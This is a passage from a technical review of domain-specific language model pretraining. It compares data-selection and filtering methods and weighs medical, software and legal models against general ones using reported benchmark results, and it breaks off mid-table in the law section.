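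The price is an independence assumption. Within a cluster, the in-domain text and the generic text must follow the same distribution. This is unlikely to be exactly true of clinical notes, which would share clusters with health websites and case reports. The KL divergence makes the cost visible, since it splits into two parts:

KL(T ‖ D) = (KL between the cluster shares) + (average KL within clusters)

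Resampling corrects the mismatch due to wrong cluster proportions but not that due to different usage within clusters. Grangier and colleagues argue that usage within a cluster need not match in practice, as long as training steps on the cluster's generic text also lower the loss on its in-domain text.

The number of clusters controls the trade-off. With few clusters, each one mixes very different texts, which badly violates the independence assumption. With many clusters, the shares become unreliable and the selected corpus shrinks. The table shows the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice exams, using 80,000 to 2 million tokens of exam questions as the in-domain text.

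| Pretraining text | Science (easy) | Science (hard) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 58.4 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Log-ratio selection | 58.9 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| Gradient alignment | 66.2 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| Classifier | 68.2 | 36.7 | 32.4 |
| Clustered, 64 clusters | 65.2 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| Clustered, 4,096 clusters | 69.7 | 36.5 | 32.6 |
| Clustered, 260,000 clusters | 71.2 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
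| Clustered, 16.7 million clusters | 62.3 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

With 16.7 million clusters, the model had a lower perplexity on the exam questions used to guide the selection than on held-out ones, a sign of overfitting. Gradient alignment is the DoGE method from the earlier comparison of mixing methods, which favours sources that push the parameters in the same direction as the in-domain text. It needed too much computation to run on more than 64 clusters, but with that number it did about as well as clustered sampling, so its disadvantage is mostly the limit on the number of clusters. Log-ratio selection did worst on two of the exams, although it required scoring the whole web corpus with two language models. Grangier and colleagues write that it improved on the classifier, but in their reported results it did worse than the classifier on all three exams.

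For medical articles, programming answers and Wikipedia, each method used about 14 million in-domain tokens to guide the selection. Every model was then fine-tuned on in-domain corpora of several sizes, and the table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Domain and in-domain tokens for fine-tuning | Ordinary web text | Gradient alignment | Classifier | Clustered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 14 million | 6.34 | 5.41 | 5.18 | 5.11 |
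| PubMed Central, 500 million | 5.38 | 5.02 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Stack Exchange, 15 million | 8.41 | 7.04 | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Stack Exchange, 1.2 billion | 5.35 | 5.30 | 5.39 | 5.38 |
| Wikipedia, 14 million | 8.53 | 8.13 | 7.83 | 7.66 |
| Wikipedia, 4.7 billion | 6.43 | 6.39 | 6.50 | 6.40 |

Selection helped a lot when in-domain text was scarce. By interpolation, a model pretrained on ordinary web text would have needed about 1 billion PubMed tokens to match what clustered sampling achieved with 14 million. The equivalent figures are roughly 130 million tokens for Stack Exchange and 280 million for Wikipedia. With 1.2 billion Stack Exchange tokens, selection no longer helped, and clustered sampling and the classifier did slightly worse than ordinary web text. If the hospital group's notes behave like PubMed articles, as assumed earlier, selection would lower its perplexity from about 5.6 to 4.9,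 although the web has very few hospital notes to select.

These gains are consistent with the coverage bound, under which wrong proportions add almost no loss, because that bound applies to a perfect predictor. A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion training tokens is far from perfect. If one web page in 1,000 were medical, the ordinary run would include only 120 million medical tokens. Resampling fills the whole run with medical or similar text, so the network no longer uses capacity on the rest. The model trained for PubMed beat the ordinary one on 97 percent of PubMed examples but on only 6 percent of web examples.

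If selection works by saving training tokens and capacity, larger models should need it less. The evidence is mixed. On the easy science exam, the gain over ordinary web text fell from 16 points at 350 million parameters to 5 points at about 7 billion, but on MMLU it rose slightly, from 2.8 to 3.6 points.

Selection also requires a large generic corpus. Grangier and colleagues cut their corpus from 34.6 trillion tokens to 120 billion, the length of the training run. Clustered sampling then repeated its selected text 22.5 times on average, and its benefit disappeared after about a quarter of the run.

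The method is affordable for a developer who starts from a downloaded model. A model trained on ordinary web text for the first 90 percent of the run and on resampled text for the last 10 percent scored 32.9 percent on MMLU, nearly as high as a model trained on resampled text throughout. Computing embeddings for all 34.6 trillion tokens took 5,400 hours on one high-end GPU, which would cost about $21,000 at the price Jiang and colleagues paid.

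### How strict should the cutoff be?

Most research on cutoffs is about quality rather than domain, but the two are closely related. *What is data quality?* (Xie, 2024) defines quality by how well a model trained on the data does on the relevant tasks, for a fixed model, computing budget and training procedure. By this definition, the best cutoff may change with the computing budget.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in models that match images to captions, that the benefit of filtering depends on the length of training. It compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs from the web with training on only the best-matched 10 percent. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered set gave 7.5 points higher accuracy across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered set was better. By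 then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and lower-quality pairs it had seen less often improved the model more than further repeats. Goyal and colleagues modelled this by halving an example's usefulness after a fixed number of repetitions. The crossover may not carry over to language models, because image–caption training compares every image with many captions and so tolerates far more repetition.

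Sedova and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They ranked a web corpus with a classifier that recognizes text like simple explanations and instruction-following examples, then treated the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent as the scarce corpus. These selections ranged from 26 million to 982 million tokens, and unselected web text filled the rest of each run. They measured the loss on the text that had trained the classifier, so the experiment tests domain selection, although they describe it as a test of quality.

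The top 5 percent gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10 percent did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 for the top 10 percent and 2.80 for the top 1 percent (perplexities of 10 and 16). Training on the top 1 percent avoided overfitting only at a mixture weight of 10 percent and only during the first part of training, while the top 10 percent could be used at weights up to 40 percent without overfitting.

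Repetition is not the only reason to loosen the cutoff. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment at Apple with more than 500 models, none of which repeated any text. The researchers ranked web pages by similarity to questions from standard benchmarks. Keeping the best 10 percent matched the accuracy of unfiltered text with about a fifth of the computing. They fitted the best share to keep, in percent, as

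best share = 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Ten times as much computing therefore raises the best share by a factor of 1.8. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, C is 6 × 10²⁰ and the best share is about 6 percent.

Six percent of the hospital group's web corpus would be 600 billion tokens, six times as many as the run could use. The classifier in the clustered-sampling experiments also worked best with a loose cutoff, accepting 2.5 percent of the web corpus, or about 865 billion tokens, for runs of 120 billion. In both cases a stricter cutoff would have left enough text to avoid repetition but still done worse, presumably because the selected text would have been too uniform.

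Scoring pages by their similarity to the closest benchmark question gave an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for scoring them by their average similarity to all the questions. Similarly, a hospital's notes include discharge summaries, radiology reports and nursing notes, and a page that closely resembles one of these is probably more useful than one that vaguely resembles them all.

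Not every study finds that the best cutoff loosens as computing increases. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments with quality classifiers, several model sizes and several training lengths, and finds no clear trend after allowing for random variation between runs. The researchers suspect that the Apple trend depends on extrapolation. Part of it does, because the models behind the Apple formula used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, whereas the recommendation to keep 30 percent applies at 10²³.

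Better training settings can also keep strict filtering useful over more passes through the data. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a web corpus with its top 10 percent, using the same total number of training tokens for both. Ten passes over the top 10 percent beat one pass over everything, provided that they raised the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and limits memorization. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 on a normalized average of 22 tasks after one pass over filtered text. After ten passes over a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double the weight decay. The advantage of filtering disappeared when the filtered corpus was too small for the model. Fang and colleagues also expect a few passes over the full corpus to work better when data is much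 scarcer than computing.

### Is no filter best in the end?

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it, using whatever model size and training length gave the lowest loss for each corpus. The raw sample had 670 million tokens, and the filters kept between 2.1 and 50 percent of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it looked unlikely ever to beat four of them.

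The test put the strictest filter at a disadvantage because that filter left only 14 million tokens. The test also measured the loss on general web text, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, none of which is a narrow domain. But it shows that large models can learn from text that most developers throw away. Adding documents with their words shuffled even lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, since words that occur together still carry information about their subject.

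Mohri and colleagues explain the difference between small and large models with a simple linear model that passes its inputs through a bottleneck of r dimensions. If the corpus mixes several tasks whose inputs never overlap, and the bottleneck has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, a model trained on unlimited data fits every task perfectly, apart from noise. With fewer dimensions, the best model leaves out whatever contributes least to the average error. Suppose web text makes up 99 percent of the corpus and notes 1 percent, and the two tasks are equally hard and need different outputs. A model with a one-dimensional bottleneck then fits the web text and learns nothing about the notes. Filtering out the web text would help this model greatly but would not help a model with two dimensions.

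The amount of training needed for raw text to overtake filtered text rises quickly as the corpus grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook one of the standard filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake the filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training runs they knew of and more than a billion times the hospital group's run of 6 × 10²⁰. Filtering should therefore still help at the group's scale.

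Text harms a model of any size when it has the same context as text in the target domain but a wrong continuation. For example, a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions and found few that contradicted the correct answers. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. However, their search looked for false statements, so it would miss true ones that mislead a model of hospital notes. For example, a health website may use "MS" for multiple sclerosis, while the abbreviation can mean something else in hospital notes.

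## Do medical models trained on medical text beat general ones?

Medical models usually beat general models of the same size and age. The lead is typically a few points, tends to be smaller for larger models, and often disappears when a newer general model comes out. In public tests, the strongest general models beat every medical model. Medical training seems to help more with hospital notes than with published medical text, but most of the evidence on notes is from 2023 or from hospitals that cannot share their data.

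Medical papers and textbooks are public, edited and common on the web, so by the coverage bound a generic corpus should work quite well for training a model of published medicine. Hospital notes are private, and doctors write them in a different style. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) gives examples such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture" and unexplained abbreviations like CTA. A model that knows a lot of medicine can still misread such text.

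### PubMedBERT and the clinical T5 models

The first medical language models continued the pretraining of BERT on medical text. BioBERT used biomedical papers and ClinicalBERT used hospital notes. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) reports that both brought substantial gains on tasks such as question answering and risk prediction. PubMedBERT was then trained from scratch on biomedical papers and beat the models that had continued from BERT on several benchmarks.

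This seems to contradict Apple's PubMed Central experiment, in which web pretraining helped until the in-domain data reached about 7 billion tokens. But BERT had trained on only 3.3 billion words of general text, so the models that started from it had little general pretraining to benefit from.

For hospital notes, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models with 220 million to 175 billion parameters. Some were versions of T5, a Google model pretrained mostly on web text. The researchers trained two sizes of T5 from scratch on the MIMIC notes from Boston, about 2 billion tokens, and passed over them at least 15 times. They also continued the pretraining of the smaller general T5 on the same notes. They then fine-tuned every T5 model on three tasks:

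- MedNLI: decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note.
- RadQA: find the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report.
- CLIP: find the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up.

The table gives accuracy for MedNLI and F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the other two.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
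| T5-Base | 220 million | Web | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| T5-Base, continued | 220 million | Web, then notes | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.772 |
| Clinical T5-Base | 220 million | Notes | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.793 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | Web | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.779 |
| Clinical T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.800 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Web | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.780 |

Comparing the web-trained and notes-trained models of each size is a fairly clean test of the effect of training text, because the networks are the same and the training runs were about equally long, at 34 billion tokens for the web models and 38 to 40 billion for the clinical ones. The clinical models scored 2 to 5 points higher on every task and were about as good as general models three and a half times their size. The models also differed in vocabulary, as the clinical ones used a vocabulary made for hospital notes,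 which needs about 11 percent fewer tokens for the same text.

The comparison between training from scratch and continued pretraining is less reliable. The continued model trained on only 13 billion tokens of notes, counting repeats, a third as many as the model trained from scratch, and the researchers suspect that its learning rate was badly chosen. The tests also favoured the clinical models, since all three tasks use records from MIMIC, the collection that supplied the training notes. A hospital with different writing habits would probably gain less from a model trained on the Boston notes and more from one trained on its own.

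The researchers calculated that Clinical T5-Large, which is cheaper to run than T5-XL, would recover its pretraining cost after processing about 40 billion tokens. They estimated that the University of Florida's hospitals produce 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a single task that reads each note once would take about two and a half years to reach that total. The hospital group would have to run the model over its entire collection more than 130 times.

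### Papers and notes teach different things

The same 2023 comparison included other groups' medical models, trained on different mixtures of papers and notes. The first three models in the table are the same size and have a similar design.

| Model | Parameters | Share of training tokens | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345 million | All general text | 0.852 | 0.684 | 0.793 |
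| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | 97% papers, 3% notes | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.805 |
| GatorTron | 345 million | 92% notes, 5% papers, 2% general | 0.883 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | All papers | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.819 |

BioClinRoBERTa did best overall, although clinical notes made up only 3 percent of its training. That was still 65 billion tokens, counting repeats. PubMedGPT, which was almost eight times larger and trained on no notes, led on the follow-up task, but on radiology questions it scored 6 points below both models trained on notes. On the US medical licensing exam, GatorTron scored 10 points lower than PubMedGPT. The exam tests the kind of knowledge that papers contain, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can read a hospital's notes.

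GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did worst on the follow-up task, with an F1 of 0.154. It had only instructions and examples in its prompt, whereas the smaller models were fine-tuned on labelled cases. Fine-tuned models beat it on that task even with just five labelled discharge summaries. GPT-3 did better than the smaller models on radiology questions when they had only 49 labelled examples. These results compare fine-tuning with prompting as much as medical text with general text.

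### What has changed since 2023

General models have since been trained on trillions of tokens instead of billions, and nearly all the newer medical models discussed below were built from one of them. Training from scratch continues at hospitals with very large collections of their own, like that of Jiang and colleagues, but even their training corpus is almost 90 percent web text.

In tests of predictions that hospitals need for their operations, general models used as downloaded did worse than smaller models pretrained and fine-tuned on clinical notes. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 27 percent in AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not. Fine-tuning must account for part of that gap, since only the smaller models were fine-tuned.

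Outside researchers cannot repeat such tests because the notes are private. Most public comparisons therefore use exam questions, published case reports or questions from websites, and mainly measure knowledge of published medicine.

### One model before and after medical training

The cleanest recent evidence comes from training a general model further on medical text and testing it before and after. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this in German. Its medical text comes from the German part of FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, rather than from journal articles or hospital notes. A large language model labelled 260,000 pages as medical or not, and a small classifier trained on those labels then sorted all 428 million pages. The classifier kept 7.3 million pages with 5.1 billion words, or 2 percent of the German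 text.

They continued the pretraining of three instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests. Further pretraining on plain text weakens that ability, so they merged each adapted model with its original by interpolating between the two sets of parameters. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of German multiple-choice medical questions.

| Model | Original | After medical pretraining | After merging |
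|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The smaller models gained about 6 points and the largest 3, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each average. When another language model compared answers to open questions side by side, the adapted Qwen model beat its original in 66 percent of comparisons. Adaptation also raised its win rate against the general 24-billion-parameter model from 9 to 31 percent. But the adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original, which Doll and colleagues attribute partly to the merging method. Merging also caused the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to mix languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before.

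Some of the gain may come from learning German rather than medicine, since the general models had trained on much more English. Doll and colleagues ran a control with unfiltered text and report that it confirmed the benefit of medical data.

In a second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) followed eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through training on the same 9.5-billion-token corpus. At 18 points during training, they merged each model with its original version and tested the result.

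The models picked up medical style faster than medical knowledge. A language model judged their open answers against those of the original models, and 90 percent of the gain on this measure came within a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion tokens to reach the same point. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped rising early, while scores for factual accuracy rose until the end. With only six models to compare on both measures, the difference in speed falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Even so, a developer who stops training once the answers read well may get a model whose medical knowledge has not improved much.

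The results were less favourable on HealthBench, a set of health conversations scored with rules written by physicians. Only two of the eight models ended above their starting point, the same two that had the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions. Continued pretraining on nearly 10 billion tokens of medical web pages therefore gave most of the models no measurable improvement on the test closest to real use.

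An adapted model can narrow the gap to a larger general one. After extra training on German medical text, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's preference score against the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would be a tie. Doll and colleagues point out that the larger model had no such extra training, so the comparison combines the benefit of adaptation with the larger model's mismatch. This combined effect is the relevant one for a hospital that can only run the smaller model.

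### Gemma and MedGemma

Google's MedGemma models are medical versions of its open Gemma 3 models, at the same sizes. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including MedGemma, on 30 medical benchmarks. They ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beats the others. The table shows the win rates on tasks with checkable answers.

| Medical model | General model | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical | Other differences |
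|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | None in size or design |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | None in size or design |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | Only the medical model has reasoning training |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen3 30B | 0.559 | 0.552 | The general model is newer |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 | None in size |

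The two Gemma pairs are the best-controlled comparisons, and medical training helped in both. However, developers who fine-tune a medical model usually train it on questions with answers as well as on medical text, so in-domain text may account for only part of the improvement.

Baichuan-M3 did slightly worse than the general Qwen model it was built on, but clearly better on open-ended tasks such as answering patients' questions (0.568 against 0.516). Warner and colleagues also report a gain for AntAngelMed, a model with 100 billion parameters, which scored 0.552 against 0.517 for its general counterpart. Elsewhere they list the same two models at 0.489 and 0.487, almost no gain, so this pair is best left out of the count.

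Medical training helped less on published case reports. Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, turned 1,089 case reports from PubMed Central into dialogues in which the model receives the history, test results and images step by step. They scored each diagnosis as 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for right. Medical training raised the average score from 0.435 to 0.485 at 4 billion parameters and from 0.591 to 0.606 at 27 billion. The share of completely correct diagnoses stayed at 2.5 percent for the smaller model and rose from 5.8 to 6.6 percent for the larger one, a difference of nine cases.

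Results for single specialties vary a lot because some have few cases. The smaller MedGemma's largest gain, 0.241, was in nephrology, and it amounts to seven points over 29 cases. The larger MedGemma had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology, and radiology makes up 62 percent of the benchmark.

In these results, as in the first German study, larger models gain less from medical training, as one would expect if large general models have already learned most of the published medicine on the web. However, Doll and colleagues cite work on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text in which the advantage of specialized models over general ones grew with model size, up to 14 billion parameters, for a fixed amount of computing.

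### When documents supply the facts

Medical training adds knowledge to a model's parameters, but a developer can also put the relevant documents in the prompt. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared the two approaches using 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. A model received the title of a meta-analysis and had to write its conclusion. Three language models then scored that conclusion from 0 to 5 for agreement with the published one.

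| What the model had to work with | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, direct answer | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Title only, step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five retrieved abstracts per question | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved abstracts per question | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the abstracts that the meta-analysis used | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

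Ha and colleagues conclude that giving models documents largely removes the benefit of medical training. With the right abstracts, MedGemma's lead over the general model fell from 0.40 to 0.14, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.2 on each score. With five retrieved abstracts per question, most of the lead remained. The search covered 25,000 abstracts, fewer than a tenth of them relevant to any of the 81 meta-analyses, and MedGemma may have been less affected by the irrelevant ones. The right abstracts raised the general model's score by 0.81, twice as much as medical training did.

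Medical training did not protect against false documents. When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in every abstract, both models scored about 1.0 because they based their conclusions on the reversed claims.

Giving a model documents seems to help most when the model knows least. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected cases from online medical communities and graded models' advice against points from verified physicians' replies. On cases from January 2026, access to medical literature raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small general model, from 8.7 to 15.5 percent. Baichuan-M3 improved only from 24.5 to 25.2 percent, and GPT-5.2 from 36.8 to 37.2 percent.

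All of this concerns published medicine. Retrieval from the literature can give a model the guideline for treating heart failure, but not the meaning of an abbreviation that only one hospital uses. The hospital group could retrieve similar notes from its own files, although MedMeta doesn't test that.

### A medical model that did worse than a general one

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared how well two models understand terms from hospital notes: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In the first test, the model read a passage from a note and chose the right definition of a term from five options. In the second, it decided whether a term in a note was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand.

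The general model scored 76.1 percent on definitions and UltraMedical 74.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On identifying jargon, the general model scored 58.8 percent and UltraMedical 53.1 percent, where guessing would have given 50. The two models disagreed on 565 of the 2,990 jargon items. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of those, and in 367 of these errors it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon.

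This pattern suggests a shifted threshold more than lost knowledge. UltraMedical tended to treat any term in a clinical passage as specialized. It caught up with the general model when Keng and Sun changed the weight of some of its internal components, without retraining the rest. Until it made that correction, a hospital that wants to explain notes to patients would still have a worse tool. The study covers one pair of models, so it shows that medical fine-tuning can fail to help with notes, but not how often it does.

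### Newer and larger general models

A medical model usually starts from a general model that is already some months old, and the next general model may overtake it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, tested both kinds of model on difficult published cases with several images each, where the model chose the final diagnosis from a list. On the English cases, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 33.9 percent, and two medical models built on it scored 36.9 and 38.7 percent. Qwen3-VL, the next general version, scored 40.2 percent with 8 billion parameters.

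A general model also outscored a medical one in each of the other comparisons. Baichuan-M2 beat the general model it was built from but narrowly lost to the newer Qwen3 on checkable tasks. In MedMeta, the general Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 2.27 without documents, while MedGemma with 27 billion scored 2.17. Medical model developers therefore have to repeat the adaptation for each new generation of general models to keep their lead.

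The table compares the best general and medical models in each test. These general models are proprietary, and their developers do not publish their sizes.

| Test | Best general model | Best medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks with checkable answers (win rate) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 0.663 | Baichuan-M3 (235 billion parameters), 0.598 |
| Open-ended medical tasks (win rate) | GPT-5.2, 0.639 | Baichuan-M3, 0.568 |
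| Cases from online medical communities | GPT-5.2, 39.2% | Baichuan-M3, 25.6% |
| Case reports in stages (0 to 2) | GPT-5, 1.140 | MedGemma 27B, 0.606 |
| Difficult cases, final diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.5, 64.6% | HuatuoGPT-Vision (7 billion), 38.7% |

General models lead in every row, but this is weak evidence about the effect of training text, because the models also differ in size, age, reasoning training and probably much else. On the online cases, MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 percent, while Qwen3-14B, a general model half its size, scored 15.4 percent, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain MedGemma's lower score. The judges may also have affected the results, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the online cases and OpenAI's models took the first two places by about 10 points.

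The general models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Unless medical models have improved as quickly, the gap is now wider.

Chen and colleagues report that medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 64.1 percent in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60 percent for the proprietary models. But these percentages could come from as few as 13 cases, so the finding is weaker evidence for specialization than it looks.

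Some hospitals cannot use the highest-scoring general models. Doll and colleagues write that data protection rules make it impractical for hospitals to send patient data to an outside service, so hospitals need models they can run themselves. Among such models, medical and general ones have similar scores. On the online cases, the medical model Baichuan-M3 scored 25.6 percent and the general gpt-oss-120b, with about half as many parameters, scored 25.0 percent. On Medmarks, Baichuan-M3 was ahead on open-ended tasks, by 0.568 to 0.551, while the general GLM-4.7 beat it on checkable ones, by 0.620 to 0.598. These scores don't measure how well a model would predict the hospital group's own notes, so the group would still have to test a medical and a general model on them.

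## Do software, law, finance and low-resource languages show the same pattern?

The best strategy for a field should depend on its coverage share and corpus size. If a field's text is public and common on the web, a general model should already predict it well, and further training on it should add little. If the text is rare on the web but the developer has billions of tokens of it, a model trained on those tokens alone should catch up, as happened on PubMed Central at about 7 billion. If the text is rare on the web and the developer has little of it, the developer should need both generic and in-domain text.

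Software and languages with little text both fit this prediction. Models trained from scratch on about 17 billion tokens for US law and 120 billion for Portuguese still mostly did worse than adapted general models, which had already trained on one or two trillion tokens.

### Software

Programmers write bug reports, feature requests, questions and answers about their code. For *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) collected 168 million such documents, mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow. After they masked the code and removed duplicates and non-English text, 18.5 billion tokens remained. Nearly all of this text is public. If a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens contained one copy of all of it, the text's coverage share would be about 0.2 percent.

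They tested 12 general models with 108 million to 3.2 billion parameters. For each, they compared the released version, the same model after continued pretraining on the software corpus, and an identical network trained from scratch on that corpus. They also continued pretraining four models made for code. In the main comparison, every run used 3.3 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models on 20 software tasks, such as deciding whether a report describes a bug, and on the seven tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of general English. The table gives average scores in percent for six of the models.

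| Model | Parameters | Software: released | Software: continued | Software: from scratch | English: released | English: continued | English: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 73.4 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 56.5 |
| ModernBERT base | 150 million | 70.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| BERT large | 334 million | 62.6 | 69.6 | 21.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 44.9 |
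| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 75.5 | 74.6 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 74.6 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 51.3 |
| StarCoder2 7B (code) | 7.2 billion | 68.0 | 75.3 | – | 64.8 | 65.8 | – |

Continued pretraining raised the software score by an average of 1.9 points across 16 models, with most of the gain coming from models that started with low scores. The two Llama models' scores changed by close to zero. Peña and Herbold suggest that the web corpora behind modern models already contained most of this text, as the coverage bound would predict.

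Training from scratch lowered the software score by an average of 9.4 points. Two of the 12 networks scored only about 21 percent and had probably failed to train properly; without them, the average drop is 3.5 points. Every run also had the same maximum learning rate of 0.00001, which suits an already trained model better than one that starts from random parameters. The models were trained on only 3.3 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the corpus. When the four smallest general models were trained on about 8 to 12 billion tokens, their average drop shrank from 2.1 points to 0.15.

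Continued pretraining did not change the average score on SuperGLUE, a test of general English ability, even though Peña and Herbold did not replay any general text. Models that fill in masked words mostly lost a few points, while models that predict the next token gained about two. ModernBERT large gained 1.1 points after 2.9 billion tokens and lost 5.6 after 3.3 billion. Peña and Herbold take this as a sign that forgetting can happen quickly, but each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. The models trained from scratch scored 9.8 points lower in English than the released ones.

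The code models started from text that covered the field less well. StarCoder2 trained mostly on code, so its training text was further from ordinary sentences about software than a general model's was. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 7.3 points on the software tasks, and the 3-billion-parameter version gained 7.1 points in general English.

Developers have far more data for source code itself. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, describe Code Llama, which was made by training the general model Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on coding tests. It also beat code models trained from scratch, so general pretraining still helped even with 500 billion tokens of in-domain data.

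### Law

Pretraining on legal text at first seemed hardly worthwhile. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier attempts. One group had gained 0.4 to 0.7 percent in F1 by pretraining on contracts. Another had raised accuracy on the US bar exam from 32.8 to 36.1 percent by pretraining on 1.6 million court cases. These small gains were puzzling because lawyers regard their language as distinct.

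Zheng and colleagues suspected that existing legal tests were too easy or too unlike the training text. They built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from more than 53,000 citations in US court decisions. The model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and chooses which of five legal rules that case established. A law student got 94 percent right, and BERT reached an F1 of about 0.6. A BERT model pretrained on US court decisions with its own legal vocabulary scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary BERT. Across this and two other legal tasks, the gain was larger when the task was more specific to law.

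According to *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), the legal corpus had 3.4 million decisions, and the model with the legal vocabulary was trained on it from scratch for two million steps. Zheng and colleagues also trained ordinary BERT for an extra million steps on Wikipedia, so longer training alone does not explain the legal model's better results. The legal corpus was larger than BERT's original training corpus, which helps explain why training from scratch worked so well, as it did for PubMedBERT in medicine.

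Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, repeated the comparison with ModernBERT, a newer model trained on two trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as BERT. The in-domain corpus was 8.3 million US court opinions, with 13 billion words or about 17 billion tokens. Stammbach tested both sizes of the model on four tasks: sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject, CaseHOLD, finding the passage that a court went on to cite, and finding the passage that answers a bar exam question. The table gives F1 for the first two tasks and, for the others, how often the right passage was among the top ten results.

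| Model | Training | Subject | CaseHOLD | Cited passage | Bar exam passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (150 million parameters) | General | 65.3 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 2.6 |
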